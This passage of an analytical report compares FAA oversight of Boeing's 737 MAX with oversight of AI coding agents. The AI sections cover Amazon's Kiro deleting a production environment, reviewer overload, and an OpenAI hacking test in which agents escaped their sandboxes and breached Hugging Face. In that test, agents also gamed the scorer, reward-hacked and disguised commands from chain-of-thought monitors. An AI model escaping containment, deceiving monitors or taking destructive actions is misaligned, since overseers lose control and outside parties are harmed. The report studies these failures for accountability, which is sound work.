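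Defenders of the system also point to its results. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines made more than 10 million flights a year and had one passenger death in total. In May 2019 the FAA's acting head told foreign regulators, "90 million flights, 7 billion passengers. We've had one fatality." The Joint Authorities Technical Review says the certification process played a major part in aviation's "exemplary safety record".

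This record is good evidence that delegation can be safe, but weaker evidence that the system the FAA used on the MAX was safe. The acting head's figure covered only American airlines, so it left out the 346 people who died on Indonesian and Ethiopian flights in aircraft his agency had certified. The FAA had probably approved most of the airliners flying in those years under its older system, in which it appointed the engineers itself. The committee names two Boeing models developed under the newer system, the 787 and the MAX, and regulators grounded both. The committee does not blame delegation for everything that went wrong with them, and two models are too few to judge the newer system by.

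### Would the FAA have caught the problem?

The House committee concluded that the FAA had delegated too much. The international reviewers focused on communication. They believed that if the FAA's specialists had known the details of MCAS, the specialists would probably have demanded a separate technical paper on it, which would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' controls. The FAA and Boeing produced 88 such papers on the MAX, none specifically about MCAS.

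One reason to doubt this is that FAA staff found no breach of the regulations when they reviewed the agency's certification of MCAS after the Lion Air crash. Their draft report, from February 2019, did identify gaps in what Boeing had told the FAA. These reviewers knew that MCAS had contributed to a crash, so engineers checking the same documents in 2016, without that knowledge, might well have passed them too. The reviewers also warned that an aircraft can comply with every regulation and still be unsafe, because nobody can write rules for every way in which complex systems might interact.

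The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (February 2021) reached a similar conclusion. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but it had still produced a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The inspector general and the international reviewers also found that the FAA had not understood MCAS, so the charge of partisanship against the House report is less persuasive, at least on the main facts.

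The FAA had the two MCAS analyses for most of the project but did not see the danger, because the documents did not give its staff a clear understanding of the system. Taking work back from Boeing would therefore not have been enough. The FAA also needed the information that Boeing's representatives had, and engineers with the time and authority to ask whether the design was safe as well as whether it complied with the rules.

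### The 2020 reform

The pressure on the FAA's tests continued after the crashes. To decide whether the MAX could fly again, the FAA ran simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Investigators for the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" these tests. Boeing did change MCAS to use both sensors.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addressed many of the failings in the MAX case. The law:

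- requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can manoeuvre the aircraft without direct input from the pilot
- stops the FAA from delegating checks on critical design features until it has examined the assumptions about how pilots will behave
- requires the FAA to approve new authorised representatives at aircraft manufacturers
- gives representatives FAA advisers and the right to speak to the agency directly
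- makes it illegal for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a representative's work.

Under these rules, the engineer who asked about the single sensor in 2015 could have asked an FAA adviser, and Boeing would have had to disclose what MCAS could do. But the law left the representatives on the manufacturers' payrolls. An expert panel set up under the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for retaliation against representatives. Managers could still affect the representatives' pay and their chances of being laid off.

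Two months after Congress acted, the inspector general concluded that "much work remains" (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). He made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted all of them.

### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a *door plug* blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills the space for an emergency exit the airline does not need. Nobody died. The NTSB found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing when the aircraft left Boeing. Workers at the company's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug so that others could repair damaged rivets. Nobody recorded the work, so nothing prompted an inspector to check that the bolts were back.

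In June 2025 the NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its workers enough training, guidance and oversight to follow the procedure for removing parts. It named the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audits as a contributing factor, because the agency had not made Boeing correct repeated failures to follow that procedure.

More than five years earlier, in June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the same factory in Renton, had written to the head of the 737 programme to warn that pressure to produce aircraft faster was damaging quality. When they met, Pierson said that the armed forces would stop production over problems like these. By his account, the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Pierson had no authority to stop the production line, and Boeing went on increasing production.

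The accident is only a partial test of the 2020 law, because the law dealt mainly with how the FAA approves designs and the missing bolts were a manufacturing fault. It is a better test of whether the FAA can solve the problem by doing more checks itself. Since 2019 the FAA had issued the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX, including this one, instead of letting Boeing do so. By that stage the cabin lining covered the place where the bolts should have been. To find the fault, an inspector would have had to be on the factory floor at the right time, or to notice from earlier audits that workers often removed parts without recording it.

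The FAA used a similar argument in September 2025, when it returned some of this work to Boeing. It allowed the company to issue final certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks, and said this would free its inspectors to spend more time watching aircraft being built. Taking alternate weeks also lets the FAA check Boeing's representatives with little extra work. If FAA inspectors regularly find more faults in their weeks than Boeing's staff find in theirs, on aircraft from the same production line, Boeing's staff are probably missing some.

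## AI coding agents at work: approvals, reviewers and outages

Boeing's representatives had years to examine one flight-control system, whereas a developer supervising an AI coding agent may have to approve dozens or hundreds of its actions in a day. A colleague may then have to review the code the agent wrote. Most of what they see is harmless, which makes it hard to stay attentive.

### An outage at Amazon

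In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers in parts of mainland China lost access to Cost Explorer, a service for tracking their cloud-computing bills. Two months later, the Financial Times reported in *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December* that the interruption had lasted 13 hours. According to four people familiar with the matter, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to the system, and Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment".

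Amazon confirmed the outage but disputed the explanation. In a public reply, it blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It added that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. In October 2025, a far larger AWS failure took ChatGPT and many other services offline for 15 hours, which Amazon blamed on a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

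Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools the same permissions as that person. Changes like these normally required a second person's approval, but the engineers involved did not need it. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

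A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the engineers had let the AI agent resolve the problem "without intervention". In its public reply, Amazon did not say whether Kiro had requested approval before deleting the environment. If Kiro was running on its own, as the employee's account suggests, nobody had to approve the deletion.

Amazon is right that an engineer with the same access could have deleted the environment by hand, but engineers seldom delete a working system to fix a fault in it. A company can therefore give them that power and rely on their judgement. Giving the same power to an agent is riskier because the company knows less about the agent's judgement. Amazon's phrase "broader permissions than expected" also suggests that nobody had checked what the engineer's role allowed. After the outage, Amazon trained staff and made peer review mandatory for access to production,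 the live systems that customers use.

Several employees said this was the second disruption in recent months involving an Amazon AI tool. If they are right, Amazon had a warning before this outage. The same senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon told the newspaper that the other incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Nobody outside the company can work out the detection lag without a date or a published account of the earlier incident.

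Amazon had also set a target for 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and was closely tracking their use. There is no evidence that the target led the engineer to use Kiro or to work without a second approval. But the target gave managers a reason to encourage AI use, and the usage figure would rise whether or not anyone checked the results.

### The website failures of March 2026

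In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping website and app failed for nearly six hours after what the company called an erroneous "software code deployment". Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reported four serious incidents on the retail website in one week. The Financial Times, in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, quoted a briefing note for engineers that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors.

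Fortune (2026) cites a CNBC report that somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. The deletion could have been a correction or an attempt to avoid embarrassment. Amazon says that none of the incidents discussed at the meeting involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

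Amazon describes the cause as "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with the fact that an engineer acted on an AI tool's advice. But somebody had also left the outdated page where the tool could use it, much as Metro had left its technicians with a 1982 test procedure. A rule that senior engineers must review AI-written code would not have prevented this incident, because the AI had written no code.

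The Financial Times reported that Amazon required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing any new approval requirement for engineers who use AI, and says the newspaper corrected some of its initial claims. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day programme of "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Amazon's denial and NDTV's account could both be true if Amazon applied the extra checks to these systems whether or not an engineer had used AI.

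The effect of job cuts is also disputed. Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts had left their units handling more urgent incidents each day, but Amazon denies that they caused the increase in outages. The company eliminated 16,000 corporate jobs in January 2026, too late to have contributed to the December outage, but it had also made earlier cuts. Settling the question would require each team's staffing and incident counts from before and after the cuts.

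### How often people approve an agent's actions

Claude Code is a coding agent made by Anthropic, an AI company. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. Its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accepted 97 per cent, and that 25 per cent of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

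Even careful reviewers can have a high approval rate. If 99 per cent of an agent's requests are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 99 per cent. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they do refuse, at least when they have a whole plan to judge.

To measure how well people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

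The testers worked in a practice environment and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own systems might do better. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It used the study to justify "auto mode", in which an automated classifier decides which actions to block, and made this the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026. The low stakes are less likely to explain the decline over a session, because they were the same throughout. The decline resembles automation complacency, although the testers who reached fifty prompts may also have differed from those who did not.

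The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. It did somewhat worse in an earlier test, missing 17 per cent (about nine) of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what users wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. Authorisation is difficult to judge when somebody asks an agent to fix a problem without specifying what it may delete. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's high-stakes changes to production themselves.

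### A company that doubled its output

Reviewing finished code takes longer than answering a prompt, and AI has increased the amount of code to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling engineers' productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured progress by the number of merged *pull requests* per engineer per month. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging it adds the changes to the shared code. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

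The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| Review received | Share of pull requests before | Share by April 2026 |
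|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. If reviewers had read every change as carefully as before, their comments would probably have increased with their workload, unless the code had improved. A reviewer can still read a change carefully and approve it without comment, since good code may need none.

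The company's overall times recovered because fewer changes went through careful human review, which did not get faster. Among pull requests that received human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first work to completion before output rose, and at least 73 hours in 2026.

A target based on merged pull requests would not have alerted managers to any of this. It is less clear whether the target caused it. Output barely changed when the officer announced the target, but each developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they began using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so the increase in output and the strain on reviewers might be smaller elsewhere.

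Studies of other organisations have produced mixed results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and reports that people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for it. In the open-source projects examined in *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people made with AI closed without an explicit review. However, in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average than those from people.

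### What the flat quality figures mean

He and colleagues found little change in two common measures of quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, also fell slightly.

These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If reviewers had started approving many changes that immediately broke the software, developers would probably have reverted more of them. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than to open a new feature.

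The merge rate is weak evidence of how well people review code, because reviewers help determine it. A team that approved every change without reading it would have a high merge rate. Reverts are better evidence, but they reflect only faults that somebody noticed, traced to a particular change and chose to undo. They omit undiscovered security weaknesses and code that works today but will be difficult to maintain.

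Using AI at the level of April 2026 multiplied each developer's pull requests by about 1.8 and reverts by 1.4, so the number of reverts rose even though their share of pull requests fell. Bug fixes grew 2.6 times, faster than new features or maintenance. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code, and they say their measures cannot rule out harm to quality.

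### One reviewer for sixty changes an hour

An invented company shows how quickly the shortage of review time becomes serious. Its AI agents produce 60 changes an hour, and a careful review takes five minutes:

60 changes × 5 minutes = 300 minutes of review per hour

That is full-time work for five people, without breaks. If the company employs only one reviewer, she has one minute for each change.

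Suppose that 2 per cent of the changes are harmful, and that a reviewer catches 80 per cent of those in five minutes but only 30 per cent in one minute. An eight-hour day brings 480 changes, of which 9.6 are harmful on average:

- Five reviewers miss 9.6 × 0.2 ≈ 1.9 harmful changes a day.
- One reviewer misses 9.6 × 0.7 ≈ 6.7.

The company has saved four salaries but lets through nearly five more harmful changes a day. Its records still show that a person approved every change. If an outage follows, an investigator will find the reviewer's name on the approval, but not the name of the manager who gave her one minute to read the code.

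The detection rates are assumptions, and real rates would depend on the code and the reviewer. A company could estimate its own by planting known faults and counting how many its reviewers find at different workloads. Five reviewers would be needed whatever the rates, because that figure is based on the number of changes and the time each one takes to review.

### Five ways to reduce the risk

Hiring four more reviewers would solve the invented company's problem until its agents produced more code. The alternatives have different costs and weaknesses.

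| Remedy | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | Staff must set and update access for each kind of task | Users widen permissions to avoid interruptions |
| Reversible actions | Backups, staged releases and practice in restoring systems | Nobody can recall leaked data, and somebody must notice the harm |
| Review by risk | Staff must classify changes and keep the rules current | A dangerous change that looks routine gets little or no review |
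| Automated review | Computing costs and time spent on false alarms | It may miss the same faults as the human reviewer |
| Limits on volume | Some changes arrive later or not at all | Managers with output targets have a reason to raise the limit |

Narrower permissions are the best place to start, because they do not depend on anyone paying attention. Kiro could not have deleted the environment if its account had lacked permission to do so. But narrower permissions take work to maintain. Anthropic describes isolating an agent from the rest of the computer as safe but "high-maintenance", because somebody must configure each new capability. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

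Making actions reversible limits the damage when a bad change gets through. An agent could, for example, switch off an old environment and leave it intact until its replacement works. Keeping both costs money, and the old one is useful only if staff can restore it quickly.

A single reviewer can catch more harmful changes by reviewing only the riskiest ones, provided the company can identify them. Suppose it selects ten of the 60 changes each hour for a full five-minute review, which takes her 50 minutes, and lets the rest through unread. If the ten include 70 per cent of the harmful changes, she catches 5.4 of the 9.6 harmful changes each day and misses 4.2, compared with the 6.7 she misses by rushing through everything. But if the selection captures fewer than 37.5 per cent of the harmful changes, she catches more by rushing. Random selection would capture only about 17 per cent.

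An automated reviewer that catches 60 per cent of harmful changes would let through 3.8 a day. Adding a rushed human reviewer who catches 30 per cent of harmful changes would reduce that to 2.7, but only if she is as likely to catch the ones the program misses as any others. If she catches only those the program has already caught, 3.8 still get through. If the program also wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless changes, it will raise about 24 false alarms a day and fewer than six correct ones, and staff may learn to ignore it.

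A limit of 12 changes an hour would let the one reviewer spend her full five minutes on each. She would miss only about 0.4 harmful changes a day, mostly because the agents would produce a fifth as many changes. The company would forgo 384 changes a day, which is a large loss if most of them are useful. It could apply the limit only to the systems where a mistake would do the most harm and accept lighter review elsewhere.

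Amazon's mandatory peer review could have stopped the December deletion if the second engineer had read the proposed change carefully. Careful review takes time, and a company that adds an approval step without allowing for that time may get more silent approvals. He et al. recommend that companies set targets for how many changes people review, and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. They also advise managers to decide in advance which changes may skip human review and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

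## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents to test how well its models could hack, and had meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI did not connect the agents with the attack until 20 July, although its staff had first seen agents online without permission about eight weeks earlier.

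OpenAI published its account, the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, is an outside account of what the agents did in the main week. OpenAI's report is almost the only source on its staff's decisions. OpenAI chose which of its own decisions to describe, whereas the NTSB investigated the Metro and Uber accidents from outside.

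### A hacking test with unsolvable tasks

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known weakness. The agent must break in and retrieve a hidden string of text, the *flag*, as proof. OpenAI ran each agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet access, but all the agents could fetch software packages from a shared service inside the company. The most active agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

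The test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI let some agents work far longer than its products allow. Agents given one of the 198 tasks rarely gave up. They probed the systems around them, found traces of one another on the shared service and turned it into a message board. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed there. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

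Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automatic scorer, whereas OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions online. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. As far as the researchers know, OpenAI had never built that check.

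### Eight weeks of warnings

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 13 May | Agents in training, unable to reach files their tasks needed, tried to get round the block and began leaving each other messages | No known response |
| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet | An internal team saw the messages and the disallowed access |
| 27 June | An agent test set off a security alert in the research network | Responders traced the alert to the test; on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
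| 4 to 5 July | Heavy agent activity made the shared service fail | Responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it, and took it offline |
| 7 July | | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and built a new message board | No known response |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | No known response |
| 16 to 17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed an attack; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
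| 19 July | Agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems | A security alert led staff to stop the tests |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack |

OpenAI's detection lag depends on which warning starts the clock:

- 55 days from about 26 May, when staff first saw agents on the internet
- 23 days from the alert of 27 June
- 9 days from the start of the breach on 11 July

The 55-day figure follows the definition of detection lag most strictly, but it has the weakest connection to the July attack. Agents on several jobs reached the internet in May, and OpenAI has found no evidence linking some of that activity to the attack. The team that saw the activity could not have known that Hugging Face would be the victim, but it had evidence that the sandbox was failing to keep agents offline. OpenAI does not say whom the team told.

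The 23-day figure is the most damaging, because by then responders had investigated the activity and understood a good deal of it.

OpenAI discovered the July breach partly by luck. The alert of 19 July concerned new activity inside its own network, and nobody at first connected it with Hugging Face. While investigating the alert, staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face, whose investigation had already found one of OpenAI's network addresses.

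Accounts differ on who alerted whom. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's timeline puts its own alert a day before the two companies compared evidence. In both accounts, the breach triggered no alarm that led OpenAI to Hugging Face.

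### The advice of 27 June

OpenAI's responders investigated the June alert, whereas nobody at Knight Capital had acted on the warning emails. The responders traced the alert to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the shared service to post messages to each other and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. The activity may have looked normal. An agent in a hacking test is supposed to attack something, so a responder who traces an attack to the test may conclude that the test is working. It takes longer to establish whether the agent is attacking its assigned target or the infrastructure around it. Staff may also have thought that the sandbox would hold, or that stopping the run would waste expensive work. These explanations are guesses, and each would call for a different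 remedy.

The word "advised" suggests that somebody else had the final say, but OpenAI does not identify that person or explain whether the on-call staff could have stopped the run themselves. An investigator therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI lacked stop authority or had it and chose not to use it.

### Restarting after two days

By 5 July the evidence was much stronger, as responders had found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised programs and altered settings on the shared service. They took it offline, preserved its contents and withdrew the agents' access. Over the next day they rebuilt the service, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and told the software's developer about the flaw. Tests resumed on 7 July. Agents used the rebuilt service to reach the internet again less than 47 hours after it came online.

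The engineers had repaired a flaw in the software, but the agents had spent weeks looking for flaws and telling each other what they found. The repair gave them a reason to look for another flaw. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not know about the message board at this point, or recognise what the agents' communication meant. The company's incident responders had identified the board on 27 June, but the information had not reached the people who would decide whether testing was safe.

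In HFACS terms, the leaders' failing looks more like "inadequate supervision" than "failure to correct a known problem", because OpenAI says they did not know about the message board. The restart also resembles Metro's restart at Fort Totten in January 2008, when technicians returned a doubtful circuit to use without a reliable test.

The delay also did a kind of harm that had no counterpart at Metro, because a model in training, unlike a faulty track circuit, may get better at escaping while engineers overlook the problem. The agents that built the second message board on 8 July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the first board and the route to the internet were available. OpenAI believes that this training probably made the agents more likely to come up with the idea of an improvised board.

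### Four upstream causes

For the July test, OpenAI switched off several safeguards that its public products include. These were *classifiers*, which are programs that block dangerous requests, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and an automatic reviewer for risky actions. OpenAI had a good reason to remove the classifiers, because blocking hacking requests would have kept it from measuring how well the model could hack. That reason is weaker for the instructions and the reviewer. An agent told to leave outside systems alone could still attack its assigned target.

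In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that its production instructions and tools could cut the rate at which agents compromised infrastructure more than 100-fold. The automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each July run that the company tested. OpenAI does not report how often the reviewer would also have interrupted legitimate hacking, which matters because the test consisted almost entirely of such hacking. Uber had a similar conflict between its software and Volvo's automatic braking, and resolved it within nine months of a fatal crash.

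The second cause was a supervision gap. AI models often write out their reasoning as they work, and OpenAI had programs that scanned this *chain of thought* for signs of misconduct. It used them mainly on agents that wrote code for its own staff, and much less in research and testing. As a result, the most capable experimental models, which worked with the fewest safeguards, also received the least of this monitoring.

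Training was the third factor. OpenAI trains its models partly by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards successful attempts and so makes similar behaviour more likely. Some tasks rewarded the result regardless of the method. Two agents earned rewards on such tasks. One had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but found a way to access the original and copied the answer. The other had to set the time on a social media post through a page that had no control for it, so it took over the machine and changed the time that way.

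OpenAI's later review found that agents probed the surrounding systems more often as one training run progressed. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same during that run, but serious cases, such as agents passing each other data they should not have shared, rose sharply. OpenAI points out that users often want agents to find shortcuts, so it is hard to distinguish acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones. Broken tasks made the problem worse because agents could only succeed at them by cheating.

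The fourth cause was the shared service. OpenAI had put each agent in its own sandbox but gave many of them the same password to a service that did not hide users' activity from one another. The agents used this service to communicate and as their main way out of the sandboxes. This was a common-cause failure, because a thousand separate sandboxes offered little redundancy once agents could defeat all of them through one service.

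### Was the breach foreseeable?

California alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI has described it as a "warning shot" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). No court has tested the allegation. OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, models that kept working for a long time, and messages that drew other agents in.

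All three had already occurred together in May. On 8 May an agent worked for an extended period on a task it could not complete and tried to break out. On 12 May another agent left a message asking for a missing file, and by the next day other agents had found such messages and begun to copy them. On 26 May agents used strangers' Hugging Face accounts, though OpenAI does not say that anyone noticed this at the time.

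By 5 July, OpenAI had seen agents get round their restrictions more than once, so it was reasonable to expect another escape. Nobody could have predicted in early July that 700 agents would attack Hugging Face, or how, and some of the weaknesses they used were unknown to the software's makers. Calling the attack "unexpected" is more accurate for OpenAI's leaders, given what they knew, than for the company as a whole, given what it had observed.

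### What the outside reviewers could examine

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

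OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The review did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation or its planned repairs. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text. The researchers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They took no payment but accepted credits for using OpenAI's models and spent about $400,000 of them.

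They also disclose that they knew a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting researchers in, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing choices, although they stand by their findings. Investigators who need a company's invitation for their next case will always face this pressure.

The review is strong evidence of what the agents did. It corrected OpenAI's account of their motive, for instance. But it provides little evidence of why staff let the June run continue or who approved the restart, because the researchers' assignment did not include investigating the people involved. NTSB investigators interviewed Metro's technicians, but nobody has published comparable interviews with OpenAI's on-call staff. At least one critic has called for an outside investigator with the NTSB's access and editorial independence.

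Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI also did not publish the instructions it gave the agents for the test. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the training data and the ability to run the models involved.

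California's lawyers say they have struggled to get information from OpenAI even with a subpoena. They allege that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but sent mostly public material and redacted messages. Not all of these incidents were necessarily successful attacks. OpenAI had disclosed 27 of them by the time of the lawsuit, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesman as saying that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has found.

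### Would the new monitor have caught it?

After the breach, OpenAI extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and testing of its most advanced models, and it aims to cover every job in which a model can use tools. It claims that the present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face if it had been running in July.

This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing and had been back on the internet for about three days before the breach. But the claim is OpenAI's own, and the company does not describe the test behind it or say how many false alarms the monitor raises. OpenAI also improved its search for this kind of behaviour after it knew what had happened. Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash had the same weakness. A better test would use incidents that the monitor's designers had never seen.

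The agents may also learn to mislead a monitor. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their commands as other commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Both findings could be right if the monitors used different records from those the researchers received, but neither report establishes whether they did.

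In October, METR and Redwood reported that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a separate pilot review. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the patches.

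Even if OpenAI's claim is right, it addresses only part of what went wrong. The June alert came 14 days before the breach, far earlier than the new monitor would have warned staff. Staff investigated the alert, understood much of what they saw and let the run continue. An extra alert on 9 or 10 July would have helped only if somebody had made a different decision.

### A pause unless staff can rule out danger

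OpenAI's new response rules bear more directly on the June decision. The company set them out in August:

- The monitoring system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of surfacing worrying activity.
- The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment.
- If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
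- OpenAI is building tools to halt whole classes of tests, and to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

In June the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The third rule requires staff to pause a run after a severe alert unless they can show that the alert is false. The June responders had already established that the activity was real, so they would have had to pause the run if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe.

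On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 p.m. Coordinated Universal Time. Staff began stopping the tests at 5:37 p.m., more than five and a half hours later. By 2:43 p.m., agents had read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. If OpenAI had taken the full 30 minutes to notify staff and they had taken another 30 to decide, staff would have paused the tests by 1:03 p.m., before the agents read those secrets.

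The rule will be hard to follow if the monitor is often wrong. Suppose it reads 20,000 agent runs a day and wrongly raises its most severe alert on one run in 1,000. Staff would then spend ten hours a day dismissing 20 false alarms, if each took the full 30 minutes. At one false alarm in 10,000 runs, they would spend one hour. Metro's experience with 8,000 alarms a week suggests that staff who receive 20 false alarms a day might begin to ignore them. OpenAI's managers would also face pressure to narrow the definition of "severe", because every unresolved alert interrupts costly work.

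As of August, OpenAI had promised but not yet made some of the most important changes. It said it would specify which teams must respond to an incident and who has the authority to pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart, but it did not say who would make those decisions. Until it does, staff facing another incident like the one on 5 July may know how to pause a test but not who can approve restarting it.

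### The Medicare portal

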